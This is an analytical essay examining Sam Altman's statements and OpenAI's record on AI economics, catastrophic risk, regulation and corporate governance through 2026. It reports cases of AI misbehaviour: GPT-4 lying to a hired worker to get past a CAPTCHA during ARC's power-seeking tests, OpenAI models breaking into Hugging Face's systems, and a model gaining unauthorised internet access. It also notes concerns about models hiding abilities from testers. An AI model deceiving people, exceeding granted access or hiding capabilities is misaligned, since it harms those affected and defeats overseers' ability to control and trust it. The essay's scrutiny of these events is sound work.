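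Altman's two statements about teachers are easier to reconcile if explaining is only part of a teacher's job. Explaining fractions may be easier than getting a class of 13-year-olds to want an explanation. Andersen suspected that a tutor that refuses to give answers would have limited appeal. Such a tutor is also of little use to a student who gives up quickly.

Altman is less hopeful about universities. He told Cowen, on Conversations with Tyler, that the value of a degree from a good state university would probably decline slightly faster than it had over the past decade. He suspected that the whole model of higher education should change, but he didn't know into what, and said he would start with 20 very different experiments. He was encouraged that many new AI schools seemed to be getting good results. Those results are weak evidence that the schools' approach works, because families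 who choose experimental schools may have children who would do well anywhere.

### The price of intelligence

Altman said that the "marginal cost of intelligence" would fall very close to zero within ten years. Marginal cost here is the cost of one more answer or task, excluding the cost of training the model. Andersen doesn't date the remark, but it closely resembles what Altman told the investor Reid Hoffman in September 2022, which would put the deadline in 2032. Altman had published a version of the idea in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, where he predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero.

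How close to zero the cost gets depends on how fast it falls each year. Over ten years, a price that halves annually falls about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024), while one that falls tenfold annually ends up ten billion times lower (10¹⁰). Altman wrote in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.

Measured prices have fallen even faster than that, at least for a while. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a broad multiple-choice exam. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a 286-fold drop in 23 months, or about nineteenfold a year. A thousandfold drop would bring it to 2 cents, so most of that drop happened within two years. A ten-billionfold drop would bring it to two billionths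 of a dollar, which is much harder to believe because computers will always need some electricity. Still, for a fixed and modest level of ability, Altman's prediction has held up very well.

But people rarely keep using models of the same ability. They move to newer reasoning models and to agents that work for hours. If the price of a token falls tenfold while a task takes a hundred times as many tokens, the task costs ten times as much. Total spending can also rise while each task gets cheaper, because people think of more tasks. Altman expects this. He told Cowen that people will always want more computing power if it is cheaper, and he acknowledges in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Token prices are also a poor guide to wages. An AI that drafts a contract for a cent saves little if a lawyer has to spend all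 day checking it.

By December 2026 Altman had extended the argument to the whole economy. Sanders reports that he said on a podcast that AI is "massively deflationary" and that GDP might go down while people's quality of life goes up a lot. This could happen to GDP in current prices, which adds up what people pay. If AI gives free medical advice to someone who used to pay $100 for it, spending falls and the patient is better off. Statisticians correct real GDP for falling prices, so a decline in real GDP would be harder to explain, unless they failed to count things that had become free.

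Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to raise productivity and slightly reduce employment over the next three years, but not to lower their selling prices significantly. Two years after promising everybody a beautiful home, Altman told Cowen that AI had no direct way of making homes cheaper any time soon, though he would be very disappointed if food prices weren't down within a decade. Cheaper food would only partly help a household that has lost a salary and still has to pay rent.

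### Basic income, Worldcoin and a share of the computers

People without an income can't buy even cheap goods. Altman has long accepted that AI could move so much wealth from workers to owners that only massive redistribution would offset the shift. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies and private land. He estimated that the tax could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade.

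He also helped fund a test of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that grew out of Y Combinator, paid 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reports that people on the larger payment were 2 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work than those on the smaller one. They also worked about 1.3 hours less a week and earned roughly $1,500 less a year. The study found no sign that the money had helped them get better jobs.

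These modest effects should reassure anyone who feared that people would simply stop working, but disappoint those who hoped cash would free people to train or hold out for a better job. The trial didn't reproduce the future Altman describes, though. Participants lived in an economy with plenty of jobs, and the $1,000 a month supplemented their wages, whereas someone whose occupation had vanished would need it to replace them. The trial also couldn't test the hardest part of a universal scheme, which is getting voters to pay for it.

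Worldcoin was meant to ensure that nobody could collect a payment twice. It scans people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb and gives each person a digital identity. The project launched its cryptocurrency in July 2023, the same week that The Atlantic published the profile. Kenya suspended the scans within days and Spain did the same in March 2024, both over the handling of personal data. The project renamed itself World in October 2024 and has since focused more on proving that internet users are human. Its identity system can help distribute money but doesn't generate any, and the people who signed up received tokens whose value depended on what others would pay for them.

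Altman proposed giving everyone on Earth one eight-billionth of the world's AI computing capacity each year, an idea he warned Andersen was "probably bad". People could use their share, sell it, or pool it with others for something like "a big cancer-curing run". Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 20 million AI chips running all year. They would provide about 175 billion chip-hours, or 22 hours for each of 8 billion people. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, each share is worth $44 a year. A million people who pooled their shares could run 2,500 chips for a year, so a project that needed 100,000 chips for that long would take 40 million people.

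Each chip-hour would have to be worth about $550 for a share to match the $1,000 a month in the OpenResearch trial. The world's chips would then earn about $96 trillion a year, nearly the output of the whole world economy. Altman was imagining roughly this situation, in which computing is by far the most valuable commodity because AI can do anything. But a share could become that valuable only if the price of computing rose enormously or there were vastly more chips. Altman also forecast that intelligence would become nearly free, which would make it harder for anyone to live on the income from selling it.

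He returned to the idea in 2024 under the name "universal basic compute". In *Our principles* he still wanted to give everyone a lot of computing power, and he suggested that governments "may need to consider new economic models". OpenAI's stated goal is now to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". This would be easier to arrange, since governments wouldn't have to agree on who owns the chips. But people could only use the service. They would have no share of the computers to sell, which is the part of the 2023 proposal that would have replaced a wage.

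## Catastrophic risk, outside oversight and OpenAI's promises

A few weeks before Andersen and Altman spoke in Singapore, Altman and Sutskever had signed an open letter that described AI as an extinction risk. In *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, Andersen asks Altman what he had in mind. Altman replies that people should take "existential calamity" seriously whether its chance is 0.5 percent or 50 percent. He says he has no exact number but is "closer to the 0.5 than the 50".

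Altman may have meant anything from a fraction of 1 percent to one in four. On an ordinary scale, the midpoint between 0.5 and 50 is 25.25, so someone who put the chance at 25 percent could have used the same phrase. On a ratio scale, which suits small risks better because 1 percent is twice as bad as 0.5, the midpoint is √(0.5 × 50) = 5 percent. He also didn't give a time period or say whether a disaster that killed half of humanity would count.

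Altman doesn't seem to have given a figure since. When a reporter asked for one on Capitol Hill in July 2026, he called the odds "very low" but refused to offer even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). That September, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. When Fortune asked Altman about a 10 percent chance, he said he didn't know how to make such an estimate. He then varied the interviewer's number without offering his own, saying that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", companies should act so as not to take the risk at all, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Altman says OpenAI's IPO 'won't happen this year'*.

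Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that no data support percentage estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. She is right that nobody can count past extinctions caused by AI, and her objection applies to Altman's 0.5 percent as much as to Anthropic's 10 percent. But a rough guess can guide a decision. Even a 0.5 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths, which supports Altman's point that the risk deserves serious attention whether it is 0.5 or 50 percent. The difference still matters when deciding whether to build the technology at all, because taking a 50 percent risk seriously would not make it acceptable to most people.

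### Pathogens and biological ratings

In 2023, Altman worried most that a future model with its own aims might create a pathogen that spreads quickly, goes unnoticed for weeks and kills half of those infected. He also mentioned AI hacking into nuclear-weapons systems. Longport, a financial news service, reports that in 2026 he told AI developers he was "very anxious" about that year's safety problems and still considered biology the greatest danger. He thought trying to block all misuse would not be enough, and wanted society to become better at withstanding whatever misuse got through.

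OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. In July 2025 it began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, and it did the same with GPT-5 a month later. High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no firm proof that ChatGPT agent could do this and applied the rating as a precaution. The next level, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people.

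The High rating concerns a person misusing a model, so even a perfectly obedient model could receive it, whereas in Altman's scenario the model itself causes the harm. Computer security was the first domain in which OpenAI reported a model near the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes preliminary evidence that Astra might reach that level.

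### Releasing models and building agents early

Altman told Andersen that OpenAI could have worked in its own building for five more years and produced something "jaw-dropping". He thought this would have been much worse for the public, which would have had no time to prepare. In his view, releasing a series of weaker models would give people time to adjust their laws, schools and habits before the powerful ones came.

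He applied similar reasoning to agents, saying it might be prudent to build an AI with real agency before the technology became too powerful, to "get more comfortable with it and develop intuitions for it". Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who taught Sutskever, agreed that researchers needed to study, while they still could, how such systems try to escape control.

A team led by Elizabeth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley had already tried something like this with GPT-4. They gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, and prompted it tens of thousands of times over seven months. It never copied itself, and Altman was fair to call it more tool than creature. But when a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, blocked it, GPT-4 asked a hired worker for help and lied to him, saying it had a vision impairment.

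Early experiments help only if later models misbehave in similar ways. Sutskever told Andersen that an AI might act differently once it became strong, or hide its abilities from testers. Early release also left the public less of the time that Altman wanted to give it, because investors and large companies in the United States and China quickly moved tens of billions of dollars into similar research after ChatGPT came out.

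In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He concluded that AI companies should be more open about serious accidents. He also said OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case (a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough).

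The incident supports Altman's case for early agents, because it gave OpenAI a warning while falling well short of a catastrophe. It is weaker support for gradual release, since models can evidently do harm before the public sees them. The warning is also useful only if OpenAI acts on it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the incident was foreseeable and that OpenAI should have updated its safety framework beforehand.

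OpenAI has not yet met the standard Altman set. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two weeks after his Fortune interview appeared, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a major training run. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

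### An inspector for AI

Altman told Andersen that he did not "see a long-term happy path" for humanity without a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He, Brockman and Sutskever had described OpenAI's proposal for one in a May 2023 essay on superintelligence. This international authority could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict what the project released. Companies could begin by adopting some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Smaller models would be exempt, and each country would decide what an AI may say.

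The nuclear agency sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. It can't punish a country that cheats, only report it to the United Nations. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. An AI inspector would have an additional problem, because anyone can copy a finished model like any other file. The best time to catch a forbidden project would be during training, when it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so the essay proposed tracking both.

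No such agency exists in December 2026. The closest things to binding rules are the European Union's AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and penalises them for breaking their own. A drawback of SB 53 is that a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with these laws. Not For Private Gain describes it as weaker than the older Preparedness Framework because, among other things, it largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. In early December, Congress was considering several bills on advanced AI but had passed none.

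Agreements between companies have moved faster, though they are voluntary. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 he might coordinate a pause with rival companies. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, Altman publicly agreed. According to a headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page, the industry was signing on to President Trump's voluntary safety pact by early October, and Altman said the world should accept that some "bad things" will happen with AI.

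Less has come of Altman's hope for "narrow" cooperation with China. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement is very narrow and puts no limits on training. In September 2026 Altman was still urging the two countries to cooperate on safety rules while they competed for the lead, and he asked the UN Security Council for shared standards. He had also told Andersen that anyone from a liberal democracy should "cheer on the success of OpenAI" rather than that of authoritarian governments. Both positions are coherent, but the second gives China an obvious reason to distrust an agreement that would preserve an American lead.

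### The November 2026 proposal

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The two men wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

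To measure capability, they suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. For a passage of N words, it is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N), where each p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

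Next-word prediction is an odd way to compare AI with people, because language models were already better at it than people before ChatGPT came out. Reasoning training and better tools can also make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Altman and Brockman do say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to what they care about.

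The essay doesn't give a number for the first limit, name anyone to enforce it or set a penalty. The 2023 essay did propose an inspector, and it had already suggested a cap on how much AI capability could grow each year. OpenAI has not dropped the idea of an international body. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that earlier in 2026 the company called for one that could slow AI development. But without inspections, each company would gain by secretly exceeding the limit and would have to trust its competitors not to do the same.

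On the same day, Anthropic announced smaller but more definite measures. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei had previously called for 60 days, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human input.

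Altman discussed the same problem on the podcast where he spoke of the "eve of the singularity". He said the companies would need "common limits about how fast and how far" self-improvement goes, and that he was not highly confident it would turn out well for people. Stanciuc reports that Altman called himself a natural accelerationist and described this as a regretful conclusion. The emphasis had changed since 2023, when he and his co-authors argued that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and might require a global surveillance regime. If they were right, OpenAI's willingness never to build superintelligence would not stop others from building it.

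### The computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, using 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything near 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

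Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. That summer he described the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This version is more generous in one way, because it isn't limited to the computing power OpenAI owned in July 2023. If that computing power doubled every year, for example, the company would have sixteen times as much by July 2027, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 1.25 percent of the total. But "safety efforts" can include work far removed from controlling a superintelligence, such as testing a chatbot for rude answers.

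OpenAI has not published accounts that would show whether it has met either version of the pledge. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could still claim to have spent the original amount, which is now small by its standards. But it failed to fulfill the pledge's purpose, because the team that was supposed to use the computers lasted less than a year.

### The stock market and the profit cap

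Altman told Andersen that he would raise "whatever it takes" but would not take OpenAI public, recalling advice never to hand control of a company to "cokeheads on Wall Street". By 2026 OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock-market offering. Filing confidentially lets a company start the regulator's review without publishing its finances. In September Altman ruled out an offering that year. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and said he was happy to deal with safety as a private company.

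Safety may not have been the only reason for delaying the offering. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, while shares in Elon Musk's newly listed SpaceX were falling. Safety concerns had not slowed Anthropic's plans for an offering, the report adds, so waiting did set OpenAI apart. OpenAI is still private, but Altman is now postponing a public offering that he previously refused to make.

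OpenAI no longer limits investors' profits at all. When it added its for-profit arm, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to causes that benefit humanity. An investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Hardly any investment returns that much, so such a cap is irrelevant to an ordinary company, but it would have mattered in the future Altman described to Andersen, where whoever owned the AI could own most of the economy.

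In October 2025 OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders, and removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and received shares that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had required directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.

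### Whether a company should steer

Andersen did not think any person or company should steer a technology this powerful, and he pointed out that OpenAI's charter had "already proved flexible". Altman partly agrees. In August 2026 he warned against leaving AI in a few companies' hands and said that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). But he says OpenAI can put safety before its shareholders. He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development.

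He has some evidence for this. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety. The company paused again from September 20 to October 1, after another model gained internet access it should not have had. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that she was weighing this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

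Shelving a flagship model costs money and gives competitors time, so these decisions count for more than statements of principle. Still, OpenAI gave up fairly little. Each pause lasted about two weeks or less and followed an embarrassing incident, when carrying on would also have hurt the company. OpenAI could also use chips freed from training to serve customers, and in September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

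The safety committee's record is encouraging but limited. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain, however, says the committee has only part-time members and no known staff of its own. In September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the corporation's board, so the nonprofit's other directors were supervising themselves.

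OpenAI's board has tried once to overrule its chief executive on a large matter, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff and the main investor could make using that power ruinous. The episode supports Andersen's doubts about founding documents more than any change in the documents' wording does.

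Andersen's main objection was that a company would be making decisions for everyone else, even if it always made the right ones. He already thought Altman was sincere, so none of the pauses resolves this objection. Only an outside body with the power to refuse permission would do so. Altman has been asking for such a body since 2023, but he has not waited for one before going ahead.

Altman's narrower claim about shareholders is easier to test. It would be much better supported if the committee blocked a very profitable model against management's wishes and the block held. OpenAI could also publish how much computing power it spends on alignment and why the committee delayed the two models. Its agreement with the attorneys general requires a yearly public report on its mission, the first due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain wants that report to confirm that the committee's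 powers would survive a stock-market offering, after which OpenAI's decisions could disappoint many more shareholders.
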